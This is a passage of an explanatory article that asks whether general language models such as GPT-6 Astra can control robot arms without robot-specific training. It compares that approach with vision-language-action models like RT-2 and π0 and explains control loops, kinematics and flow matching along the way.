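# Whether the general ability of large language models carries over to robots without robot training, and what that means for who leads in AI

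## How robots are controlled and what transfer would mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude also take images and can operate software tools, and people use them for work including programming and legal drafting. In 2026, some of these general models began to move robot arms, although their makers did not sell them as robot controllers. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, described how Astra specifies the exact positions that a robot's gripper should move to, whereas earlier general models had mostly given instructions for other software to carry out.

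How much this matters depends on transfer, which is good performance in one domain as a result of training in others. If a network that learned from text and pictures can also move a hand well, then progress in chatbots also advances robotics. Roboticists disagree about how far this is true, partly because "controlling a robot" includes several quite different tasks.

### The control loop

A robot acts in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors measure its surroundings and posture, a program computes a movement, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. This program is called the policy, and today it is usually a neural network. The policy in *Body Schema Policy* (2026) is typical. It takes a camera image and readings of the robot's posture and returns an action chunk, a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the policy computes the next chunk.

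Most of the dispute about general models concerns manipulation, which means grasping, moving and reshaping objects with a robot arm or hand. The gripper or hand at the end of the arm is called the end-effector. Six numbers specify its target position and orientation, three for each, and a seventh is for opening or closing the fingers.

An arm has no motor for "forward" or "up", however. It has a motor at each joint. Working out where the hand ends up for a given set of joint angles is forward kinematics, and it only requires following the chain of joints outward from the base. Robots more often need the reverse, inverse kinematics: given where the hand should be, compute the joint angles. Take a flat arm with two segments, each half a metre long, a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂. The hand sits at

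x = 0.5 cos θ₁ + 0.5 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 0.5 sin θ₁ + 0.5 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The software solves these equations for the angles that put the hand half a metre out and half a metre up, and finds two answers. Either the upper arm lies flat and the elbow bends 90 degrees upward, or the upper arm stands upright and the elbow bends 90 degrees forward. An arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many answers, and the software has to choose one. The system in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) set a new target for the hand 30 times a second, used a standard software library to convert each target into seven joint angles, and tracked the result with another loop running at 300 steps a second. The conversion is ordinary geometry and requires no learned model, so a general model that can specify where the hand should go doesn't also have to work out the joint angles.

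Angles still have to become force. *Tune to Learn* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a Franka arm, a common research robot. A learned policy issues target joint angles 50 times a second, and a controller computes the torque (turning force) for each joint 1,000 times a second:

torque = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × (joint speed) + a correction computed in advance

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second like a damper that keeps it from overshooting. Zhang and Deng (2026) found some version of this arrangement nearly everywhere in their survey of the field, *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. Policies issue positions 5 to 50 times a second, and faster loops underneath turn them into force. The drawback is that a spring pulls harder the further it is from its target, so an arm whose target lies below the table top will press on the table with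 growing force until something gives way or a safety limit stops it.

### The ladder of control interfaces

A general model can command the robot at any level of this chain. That level is the control interface, and the lower it is, the more the model has to do itself.

| What the model issues | For a mug on a table | What other software supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motor forces | A torque for every joint, hundreds of times a second | Only the motors' own electronics |
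| Joint angles | A target angle for every joint | The loop that turns angles into torque |
| End-effector positions | "12 cm forward, 3 cm down, close the gripper" | Inverse kinematics and the torque loop |
| Program code | A script that finds the mug and calls functions to reach and grasp | Usually those functions, and often object detection |
| Instructions | "Pick up the mug" | A complete policy that does the picking up |

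*A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing systems along a related range. At one end, software translates a command into a formal statement, such as a logical formula, which other programs then carry out. At the other, a neural network turns language and images directly into robot movements, in the extreme case from "pixels to torque". Code is hard to place on this range because a program can either call a grasping function that someone else wrote or compute the torques itself. In the second case, it runs at the speed of the computer rather than that of the model that wrote it.

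The interface through which a language model controls a robot can determine whether it succeeds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, gave the same models control of several robot bodies, mostly simulated, through different interfaces. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that already knew how to move. On a simulated robot dog, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote good balancing programs but did far worse when they set the motor forces step by step. It is therefore hard to judge a claim that a model "controls a robot" without knowing the interface.

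A robot's body also affects how much delay it can tolerate. If a model takes five seconds to choose the next movement, an arm bolted to a table can usually wait without harm, but a walking robot falls over. The delay between what a robot senses and the command that responds to it is called latency. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands in many of their tests so that latency would not dominate the results.

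### What could transfer

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a mug of coffee from the kitchen table. The robot first has to understand the task, which means identifying the mug and recognizing that a full mug must stay upright, that the handle is a sensible place to hold it, and that a gripper already holding a spoon must put the spoon down. People have often written about and photographed such things, so it is unsurprising that a general model has learned them.

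The system then has to choose where the hand should go. It must work out from a camera image how far away the handle is, at what angle the gripper should approach, and which path avoids the milk carton. This geometry has to be fairly precise, since an error of two centimetres can make the gripper miss the handle.

Then the fingers touch the mug, which is heavier than it looked and begins to slide. The robot now needs dexterous control in real time, which in people is largely a reflex. Zhang and Deng cite experiments in which grip force rises about 74 milliseconds after a small slip, before the person is aware of it, whereas a deliberate reaction takes roughly 150 milliseconds or more. They also describe experiments in which people with numbed fingertips squeezed far too hard and dropped some of the objects, even though they knew what they were lifting and could see their fingers.

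A general model might similarly explain in detail how to lift a full mug, and even guide the gripper to the handle, but still spill the coffee because its next command arrives seconds after the mug slips. Action chunks keep the arm moving while the model makes its next decision, but they do not remove this problem. If the mug slips in the middle of a chunk, only the spring-like loop underneath responds, and it holds the planned positions even if they no longer make sense. Anthropic saw a milder gap in 2026 in Project Fetch, its trials with a robot dog, where the latest Claude models still struggled to use the robot to move a beach ball precisely.

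Some jobs don't need all of this. Reflexes hardly matter when a robot with a rubber-lined gripper lifts an empty mug and has no need to hurry, and a good deal of laboratory and light factory work may be closer to that than to lifting a full mug. So a model could be useful on a robot without having anything like a human hand's reflexes, though this would be a narrower success than the phrase "transfer to robotics" suggests.

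### Why skill with language seemed to say little about skill with hands

For decades, experience in robotics suggested that such transfer was unlikely. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did their work about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By the time he wrote, his own university, Carnegie Mellon, had built computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. Moravec attributed this gap to evolution. Seeing and moving have been matters of survival for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain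 do them superbly and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. The observation that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's paradox is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look like a paradox. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning suddenly improved performance around 2012 and 2013, and he warns against taking "false comfort" from the paradox about robotics. Moravec was also comparing separate programs, and nothing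 in a 1991 chess computer could have helped a robot arm. His examples show that movement was harder to build than chess, but they leave open whether one network trained on a large share of human writing and pictures would learn some of both.

Many roboticists doubted that the general ability of language models would carry over to robots. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, told Communications of the ACM, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." In the same article, Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, attributed the difficulty to grounding, saying that language models lacked the physical context required for a task such as opening a jar.

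The first well-known systems that joined language models to robots took this division for granted. In SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google, the robot had a library of short skills such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the can". The researchers had trained policies beforehand that took the short description of a skill and carried it out. For every skill the system multiplied two probabilities:

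score = (probability that the skill is a useful next step) × (probability that it would succeed from here)

The language model supplied the first number, and the second came from a network that had learned by trial and error when each skill tends to work. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the system added that step to the text, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest. When asked to help with a spill, SayCan fetched a sponge, while a language model by itself might suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot could not use.

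Ahn and colleagues scored planning and execution separately, providing a rare early measurement of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system chose the right steps 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, planning slipped only to 81%, but execution fell to 60%. On 21 requests that involved drawers, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks. With a weaker language model, planning fell from 84% to 70% and execution from 74% to 61%, so the ratio of execution to planning hardly changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. The better language model improved the robot's plans but not its ability to carry them out.

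*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), also from Google, gave the language model a lower level of control by having it write short Python programs that called functions for seeing and moving. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", the program moves the gripper to the can, grasps it, reads the gripper's position, shifts it by 0.1 along one axis and lets go. No one had to train a separate skill for "a bit to the right". In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, the method succeeded on 80% of unfamiliar multi-step tasks and 62% of unfamiliar tasks that required spatial precision, while a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations scored about zero on both. On familiar precision tasks, the trained policy did better, 97% to 89%. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their programs could do only what the supplied movement functions allowed. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey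 of code-writing models, still calls this the central bottleneck, because code is made of discrete symbols, while physical movement is continuous and depends on contact and calibration.

By 2024 there were signs that language models could do more than plan. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024) gave GPT-4 an object detector but no ready-made movements, and asked it for the full path of the gripper in 30 everyday tasks, such as wiping a plate with a sponge. With no examples or robot training, it managed most of the tasks at least some of the time. On intricate shapes such as a circle or a star, it succeeded 60% of the time when it wrote code to generate the points and 10% when it listed the points itself. The robot followed each path without looking again until the end, so the experiment tested whether GPT-4 could work out where the gripper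 should go, but could not test whether it could react during the movement.

The older view persisted after that result. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, MIT, September 2026) describes it as the belief that language models could plan but were unsuited to full control, because they were too slow, had poor spatial sense and understood too little of physical cause and effect. Isola thinks these limits are "starting to melt away", though he still considers delay and reliability real problems.

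If general ability carries over to robots, the companies with the best general models will lead in robotics too. Those models run in data centres, so any robot with an internet connection could use them. If robots instead need training on records of robots acting, or a learned model of how the physical world responds, the ranking of companies will be different and will depend on robot data and hardware.

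## The view that general models can run robots as they are

People who hold this view regard a robot as another tool that a general model can use. Such a model can already call a calculator, search the web or operate a computer, each time sending a command and reading the result. Isola argues that a robot fits the same pattern, and describes Claude as the puppeteer of a robot body. Someone has to give the model access to the robot's sensors and motor commands, but the robot needs no new parts or onboard computer. On this view, a car might be as easy to control as a factory arm.

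Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have fitted to that type of machine, so new abilities arrive slowly and one product at a time. If Isola is right, a device with no intelligence today could gain it tomorrow "with just a software update" and improve again whenever a better general model came out. He grants that robots controlled by language models are "still far less performant than dedicated solutions", and he warns that hackers could exploit the connection between model and robot. But his main claim is about how fast ability would spread, so low test scores in 2026 don't refute it. A mediocre skill that every connected robot can use may matter more than an excellent one on a single assembly line, provided it becomes good enough to be worth using and manufacturers open their machines to it.

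Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, spoke publicly about GPT-6 Astra twice in October 2026, according to 徐 (2026) in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, an article on how the robotics industry reacted to the model. Wang said his biggest past mistake was not believing in AI enough. He said the model could guide a robot to find a palette, change paints and clean the brush, even though Unitree had not trained it at all. He thought that robots might tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might bring a breakthrough in robot intelligence. In October he estimated that general-purpose robots were one to two years away, down from his August estimate of two to three.

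The forecast depends on how quickly each new model improves on the last, and recent improvement has been fast. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF measured a rise from 19.6% to 41.2% on 16 two-armed tasks in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These are only two measurements, and the remaining tasks may be harder than those already solved. Wang sells robot bodies, so he stands to gain if someone else supplies a capable model to control them.

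### From picture to movement

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, used a fairly minimal setup in which GPT-6 Astra does all the planning. The model receives an instruction, camera pictures and the current position of the hand. It reasons about them and issues a command that specifies a distance in metres along each of three axes, a rotation, and a gripper setting between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then works out the joint angles by inverse kinematics, rejects movements that the joints cannot make, and moves the hand in increments of at most one centimetre, stopping by default after at most ten. The software returns new pictures and any remaining gap between where the hand is and where the model sent it, and the model decides what to do next. The software does not check whether the arm will hit something or whether a grasp will hold, so the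 model has to anticipate both.

Set-ups differ in how often the model gets new pictures. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual seven numbers per arm for each command. Its simulated robot carries out 25 commands a second, and Astra issues between 5 and 25 at once, so the arm moves for between a fifth of a second and a full second before the model gets new pictures. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the model gets them after one to five steps. Longer chunks need fewer calls to a slow and expensive model, but the arm travels further on old information.

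Much can go wrong in judging distance. A picture fixes the direction of an object quite precisely, while its distance is partly a matter of inference. If an object appears u pixels to the right of the image centre, and the camera's focal length is f pixels, then

distance to the right = u × (distance from the camera) / f

and the same rule applies up and down. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels looks horizontally across a table, and a block appears 60 pixels to the right of the centre and 150 pixels below it. If the block is 80 cm away, it lies 8 cm to the right and 20 cm down. A model that takes the distance to be 77 cm will put it 7.7 cm to the right and about 19 cm down. The sideways error is 3 mm, but the error along the line of sight is ten times as large. This is a realistic mistake: in three tasks that Zhou and colleagues examined, Astra's distance estimates were wrong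 by 1.9, 3.8 and 3.4 cm on average.

The following invented example shows the effect of such a mistake. The block is a 4 cm cube. The gripper points down, and its 1.5 cm wide fingers close from the left and right. Positions are in centimetres from the camera, in the order forward, right, up. The hand starts at (73, 4, −9), and the three rotation numbers stay at zero.

| Command: movement and gripper (1 open, 0 closed) | Position afterwards | What the model learns |
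| --- | --- | --- |
| (+4, +4, −5), 1 | (77, 8, −14) | The hand seems to be above the block |
| (0, 0, −5), 1 | (77, 8, −19) | The hand has reached its target |
| (0, 0, 0), 0 | (77, 8, −19) | The fingers close completely, and the wrist camera shows the block just beyond them |
| (0, 0, +5), 1 | (77, 8, −14) | The gripper is open and clear of the block |
| (+3, 0, 0), 1 | (80, 8, −14) | The block is now directly below |
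| (0, 0, −5), 1 | (80, 8, −19) | The fingers are on either side of the block |
| (0, 0, 0), 0 | (80, 8, −19) | The fingers stop half closed, so something is between them |
| (0, 0, +10), 0 | (80, 8, −9) | The block has left the table |

Correcting the miss depends on identifying its cause. After the third command the software reports no remaining gap, so the arm went where the model sent it and the estimate of the block's position was wrong. If the hand had stopped 2 cm short, an obstacle would have been a more likely explanation, and pushing forward would have been a bad idea. The example takes eight commands, while Astra used about 20 to 35 per attempt in the simulated household tasks on which Zhou and colleagues compared kinds of input.

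That failure is also mild, because the hand misses and the block stays where it was. When Astra reached for a drawer handle in one simulated task, it moved the arm too far, hit the corner of the cabinet and ended up with the wrist out of line. When it had to put a mug into a microwave, it kept trying to grasp from above, although the door was in the way. Moving the hand three centimetres doesn't help when the whole approach is wrong. Better distance information doesn't fully solve this either, since Astra still failed about a third of the time on four demanding tasks when given the exact distance of every visible surface.

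### Reasons to expect the skill to carry over

An early sign that Astra might be able to control a robot was its skill at spatial tasks on a screen. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives it 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for its predecessor. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right item in a screenshot, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. OpenAI also showed 3D models that Astra had made, including a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Williams recounts that these prompted people to ask whether it could handle a robot too.

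There is good reason to see a connection, because a model uses the same loop to operate a computer and to move the arm. On a computer, it looks at a screenshot, picks a point, clicks, and looks at the new screenshot. To move the arm, it outputs seven numbers instead of two coordinates. But a mouse pointer lands exactly where the model sends it, a button on a screen does not slide away when touched, and the user can undo most mistakes. A robot handling a real gearbox also has to use its cameras to measure the dimensions that a designer would choose.

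Xu Huazhe, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, said his team split the lower end of a flower's stem in two, so that it would not easily fit through the neck of a vase, and asked Astra to put the flower in. Astra pinched the two halves together and then pushed the stem in. Xu attributed this to an understanding of three-dimensional space, which he thinks already helps with many tasks in which nothing moves quickly. He also said that Astra, when connected to an unfamiliar robot, soon finds out how fast the robot moves and how far it can reach. After hitting a table, he said, Astra concluded that the table was rather high and raised the hand.

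Results on abstract games offer similar evidence. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when it used OpenAI's own features for carrying its reasoning forward. Astra turned the games into compact symbolic models and wrote notes in its own shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, extended it to cover combat and moving patrols, and added a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

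A new robot in a strange kitchen is also an unfamiliar system, and a model that could work out its rules after a few actions would not need thousands of recorded examples. This is probably the best argument for expecting general ability to carry over, because it does not require the model to have met anything like the robot before. But ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same move in the same situation always has the same result. A robot's grip on a mug may hold on one attempt and slip on the next because of a film of grease that its cameras miss, and it is not clear that symbolic rules would help much with that.

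General models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the network. This is called in-context learning (ICL), and Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried it with a physical task. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Xiao's team filmed a person doing something new, gave the recording to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had Astra control an arm to do it the same way, which worked the first time. Xiao calls this "physical ICL". If it worked reliably, anyone could teach a robot a task by filming it with a phone.

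More systematic tests suggest that a video by itself is often not enough. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra various kinds of example for five simulated tasks, with 50 attempts for each kind:

| Examples in the prompt | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 64% |
| First and last pictures only | 46% |
| A sequence of video frames | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Video frames and recorded arm movements | 82% |
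| Video frames, written steps and recorded arm movements | 86% |

The frames sometimes helped Astra pick the right object, but they didn't show it how to reach the object without hitting something. Recorded movements did show this, and Astra used them to change the angle of the arm and get the mug into the microwave. The samples are small: 64% and 82% are 32 and 41 successes out of 50. The frames also came from demonstrations of the simulated task rather than a film of a person, so this result doesn't contradict Xiao's, but it does make it risky to generalize from a single success.

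Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on a real arm. Across three tasks, Astra's average progress was 14 points out of 100 with no demonstration, 63 with one and 79 with three. The prompt included each demonstration's pictures, recorded arm movements and results, so the model needed robot data but no robot training. This qualifies the claim that general models can run robots as they are, though the amount of data was fairly small. By comparison, Google trained RT-2, an earlier model that controlled a robot directly, on 130,000 robot demonstrations, although those covered many tasks.

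### Learning from failure

In the demonstration that attracted the most attention, Astra corrected its own painting over several attempts. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a small robot arm, gave it brushes and a reference picture, and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm, an SO-101, costs about $150 according to 机器之心. Astra planned where to put the brush and watched through a camera as it painted. After each painting, it reviewed the recording, adjusted the position and pressure of its strokes, and started again on a fresh sheet. The first attempt was a set of wobbly lines, the second showed the outline of the bridge, and the towers and cables became clearer after that. Williams shows five attempts, while 徐 mentions four.

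A cheap arm is imprecise, so a good picture from one suggests that the model learned to compensate for the arm's faults. Painting is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The paper stays still, a bad stroke does no harm, and every error remains visible to the model, whereas a failed grasp often leaves much less evidence.

Broader evidence also suggests that general models have become better at using their failures. When Berman and colleagues tested successive Claude models on simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, most newer models did about as badly as older ones on the first attempt but better on later attempts. A model's own experience seems to matter for manipulation too. Liu and colleagues divided the 24 records that fit in each prompt between a demonstration and Astra's own earlier actions. Scores fell on three of four tasks when 22 records came from the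 demonstration and two from Astra's own actions.

This learning is still limited. Berman and colleagues deleted most of the history from the models' prompts during manipulation tasks, keeping the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only one model did significantly worse, so the others were apparently making little use of the deleted turns. In another test, models had to plan a simulated robot dog's whole route from a map before it set off. A few practice runs were enough for an L-shaped hallway, but on a harder course neither of the two strongest Claude models completed a trial even after twenty practice runs.

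The painting does not show whether Astra learned something about handling a brush or only how to paint that bridge with that arm. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that can distinguish general lessons from those that fit only the practice setting. A model controls a simulated humanoid and practises each task in five episodes. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, keeping only the notes and code it wrote.

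### What a demonstration can establish

A video of Astra guiding the hand to produce a recognizable painting shows that the older view that language models could only plan was too strong. An OpenAI employee chose the task and published the result, but a single genuine success is still enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

People post videos of the attempts that worked, and viewers don't know how many other attempts there were or which tasks nobody filmed. In trials by the independent tester Robocurve, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, so a short clip of either task could be misleading. Videos can also hide how slow the robots are. Someone in the industry told 徐 that most of the circulating videos have to run at 16 or 32 times normal speed to be bearable to watch. A video also doesn't show how much work the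 surrounding software did or what was in the model's training data.

### Doubts among roboticists

The researchers Williams interviewed had seen the same results but disagreed about them. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said that Astra had "kind of shocked people" but that "currently it's not very useful". Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, did not expect it to "just take over everything" in robotics. Shen objected that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot would probably still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

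The last objection is weaker for an arm on a bench, because a very simple program can stop the arm if the connection drops. A humanoid on a staircase needs a much more capable program, so the system again includes a specialised robot model.

Slow reactions would matter less if another layer supplied the reflexes. Xu Huazhe describes a system in which Astra issues instructions to move the hand two centimetres to the right, then a little further forward if the grasp fails, while a lower layer acts like a reflex system. This defence of the view holds as long as the lower layer is only geometry and a spring-like motor controller. If that layer has to respond intelligently when a mug slips, it will probably need training on robots, and the general model will no longer be running the robot by itself.

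Opinion in the wider field is just as divided. Jia Peng, who co-founded a Chinese robotics company, accepts that Astra has a general understanding of space but thinks it will take three to five years to become productive, compared with Wang's estimate of one to two. 徐 also relays an account of an informal survey of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference, in autumn 2026. About a third reportedly said that robotics research was over, and the largest group saw large models as useful tools. The survey was informal and the account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how opinion was split, but it does suggest that researchers were taking the question seriously.

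Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, gave Williams the most optimistic answer, saying it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and action. But the maker of such a model might also have trained it on robot movements. Some people in the industry expect Astra's weaknesses to fade once its successors have learned from enough data on physical contact. OpenAI sharply increased its recruitment for robotics in September. If GPT-7 handled a full mug well because OpenAI had trained it on recordings of robots, Wang's forecast would have come true, but the claim that general models need no such training would still be wrong.

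## The view that robots need training on robot actions

A cook can write "fold in the egg whites gently" and film the spoon moving through the bowl, but neither the words nor the film records how hard the cook pushed. Roboticists who train models on robot data think missing information like this explains why a general model can describe a task it can't perform. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence, argues that what language models understand of physical interaction rests "entirely on abstract descriptions". It concludes that a model will have to train on data from robots to match a person's physical versatility. Google DeepMind's robotics group, the humanoid maker Figure and the startup Skild also train models for robots.

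The usual way to collect such data is teleoperation, in which a human operator steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the robot's posture and the commands. A network then learns to predict the operator's next command from what the robot sensed at that moment. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings capture dexterous work poorly, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

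Most of these robot recordings don't measure force directly either. The π0 model, for example, receives images, an instruction and joint angles, but no touch data. But a robot's joint controller behaves like a spring, so when an arm stops short of its commanded position, the size of the gap indicates how hard it is pushing. A film of a cook doesn't provide this information. Robot recordings also show exactly what each command did and when, which is probably their main advantage over text and pictures.

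### Movements as text

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known vision-language-action model (VLA), a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The researchers started with models that could already answer questions about pictures. These models produce text as tokens (words, parts of words or numbers), so the researchers wrote the robot's movements as tokens too.

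Each command was eight whole numbers, the usual seven for the hand and gripper and one that indicated whether the task was finished. To turn a distance into a whole number, the software divided the permitted range into 256 equal bins. If the range for forward movement were −10 to +10 cm, each bin would be about 0.8 mm wide, and "3 cm forward" would become 166. Training then resembled ordinary question answering, in which the model saw a picture, a question about what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and the correct string of numbers. When the model controlled a robot, the software let it choose only tokens that stood for valid movements.

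Brohan and colleagues further trained the models on the robot recordings mixed with the web pictures and text from their original training. This worked better on unfamiliar tasks than further training on robot data alone, apparently because it kept the models from forgetting what they had learned from the web. Training the same network from scratch on robot data worked very poorly.

The 130,000 robot demonstrations came from 13 robots that Google ran in an office kitchen over 17 months. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better on familiar tasks than a much smaller model trained on the same recordings. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often. When an instruction required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3, the best version succeeded more than three times as often. A version that wrote a short plan before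 moving could work out that a rock would serve as a hammer.

But the web data gave RT-2 no new movements. The model could set a can down on a picture of a heart because it had learned to set cans down from the robot recordings and to recognize hearts from the web. If the recordings had contained no wiping motion, the model would not have learned one, however many descriptions of wiping it had been trained on.

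This finding does not establish a general limit on transfer, although believers in robot data often treat it as one. Brohan and colleagues attributed it to the small variety of skills in their recordings. RT-2 also learned by copying recorded commands, which did little to encourage it to produce others. GPT-6 Astra works out a movement in words and coordinates, so it can try things that no demonstrator did. For example, it pinched a split flower stem together before putting it into a vase. The 2023 finding about RT-2 may therefore not apply to a model that reasons about each movement.

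RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), issued one to three commands a second, and a version with 5 billion parameters issued about five.

### Continuous movements

Folding a shirt takes much faster control than this. A two-armed robot may need 50 commands a second with 14 numbers in each, or 700 numbers for one second of movement. Generating them one at a time is too slow, so π0 uses a method called flow matching to generate the whole second of movement at once, in an action chunk.

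Predicting a single path can also fail when people demonstrate a task in different ways. Suppose half of them moved the arm to the left of a milk carton and half to the right. A network trained to predict one path minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of the two, which goes straight through the carton. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into one of the paths that people took.

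Let A be the chunk of 50 commands that the demonstrator gave, and o what the robot observed: two or three images, the instruction and the joint angles. Let ε be a set of random numbers of the same size as A, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training first mixes the real commands with the noise:

Aᵗ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here Aᵗ stands for the mixture at a given τ. It is pure noise when τ is 0 and the demonstrator's commands when τ is 1. The network v, whose adjustable weights are θ, receives the mixture and the observation and has to predict the direction from the noise to the real commands:

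loss = average of ‖v_θ(Aᵗ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences over every number in the chunk. The average runs over many demonstrations, random draws of ε and values of τ, and training adjusts θ to make the loss smaller. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their procedure for generating movements only works with the sign shown here.)

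To control a robot, the software draws fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the network's prediction:

new mixture = old mixture + 0.1 × v_θ(old mixture, o)

If the demonstrator's command for one number in the chunk was 0.8 and the noise was −0.6, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.25, and the correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. If a trained network starts from −0.6 and predicts 1.4 at each of ten steps, the value rises by 0.14 per step and reaches 0.8. When there are two good paths around the carton, the predictions change from step to step, and the random starting point determines whether the arm passes on the left or the right.

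Most of π0 is an existing vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Black and colleagues added an "action expert", a separate set of 300 million parameters that handles the robot's posture and movements. For each chunk of actions, the vision-language model processes the images and the instruction once, and only the action expert has to run ten times. This lets the robot receive up to 50 commands a second.

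They trained the model in two stages. The first used a broad mixture of demonstrations, including clumsy ones with mistakes and recoveries, because a model trained only on fluent work doesn't learn how to recover from errors such as dropping a sock. The second used smaller sets of fluent demonstrations, from 5 hours for the simplest tasks to 100 hours or more for the hardest, because a model trained only on the broad mixture works sloppily. The finished system could take crumpled laundry out of a bin, fold it and stack it. General models had no comparable result at the time, and in Xu Huazhe's tests in September 2026, Astra still couldn't fold clothes.

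### What the web adds and what robots add

Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.5*, gives better evidence of what each kind of training data contributes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained it on web pictures and text, recordings from many kinds of robot, and about 400 hours of wheeled two-armed robots doing chores in around 100 homes. Those 400 hours most resembled the final test, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources.

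The model combined RT-2's approach with that of π0 in a single objective:

loss = (error in predicting tokens) + α × (flow-matching error)

The number α sets how much the second part counts. In the first stage, α was 0 and the model learned movements as compressed tokens, which makes training much faster. In the second stage, the researchers added the action expert and set α to 10 so that the finished model could produce smooth chunks quickly. Predicting tokens throughout also helped the model keep its language ability.

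Black and colleagues then tested robots in three homes that were not in the training data, where the robots put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and items in drawers. To find out how much variety the training needed, they compared models trained on recordings made in 3 to 104 locations, keeping the amount of data the same. Performance generally improved with more locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well in mock homes as a control model trained on data from those same homes.

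They also left out one kind of data at a time. Without the recordings from other robots, the model did significantly worse at chores. Without the web data, its performance at chores did not change by a statistically significant amount, but it became significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. So, much as in RT-2, the web data mainly helped the robot find the right object, and the data from other robots helped it handle the object.

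This is probably the best direct evidence for the view, though it understates what web data contributed. Every version of π0.5 started from a vision-language model already trained on web data, and the experiment removed only the additional web data used during robot training. The earlier π0 study tested a version without that pretraining, which did worse but was also about a seventh of the size. Black and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

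### The data gap

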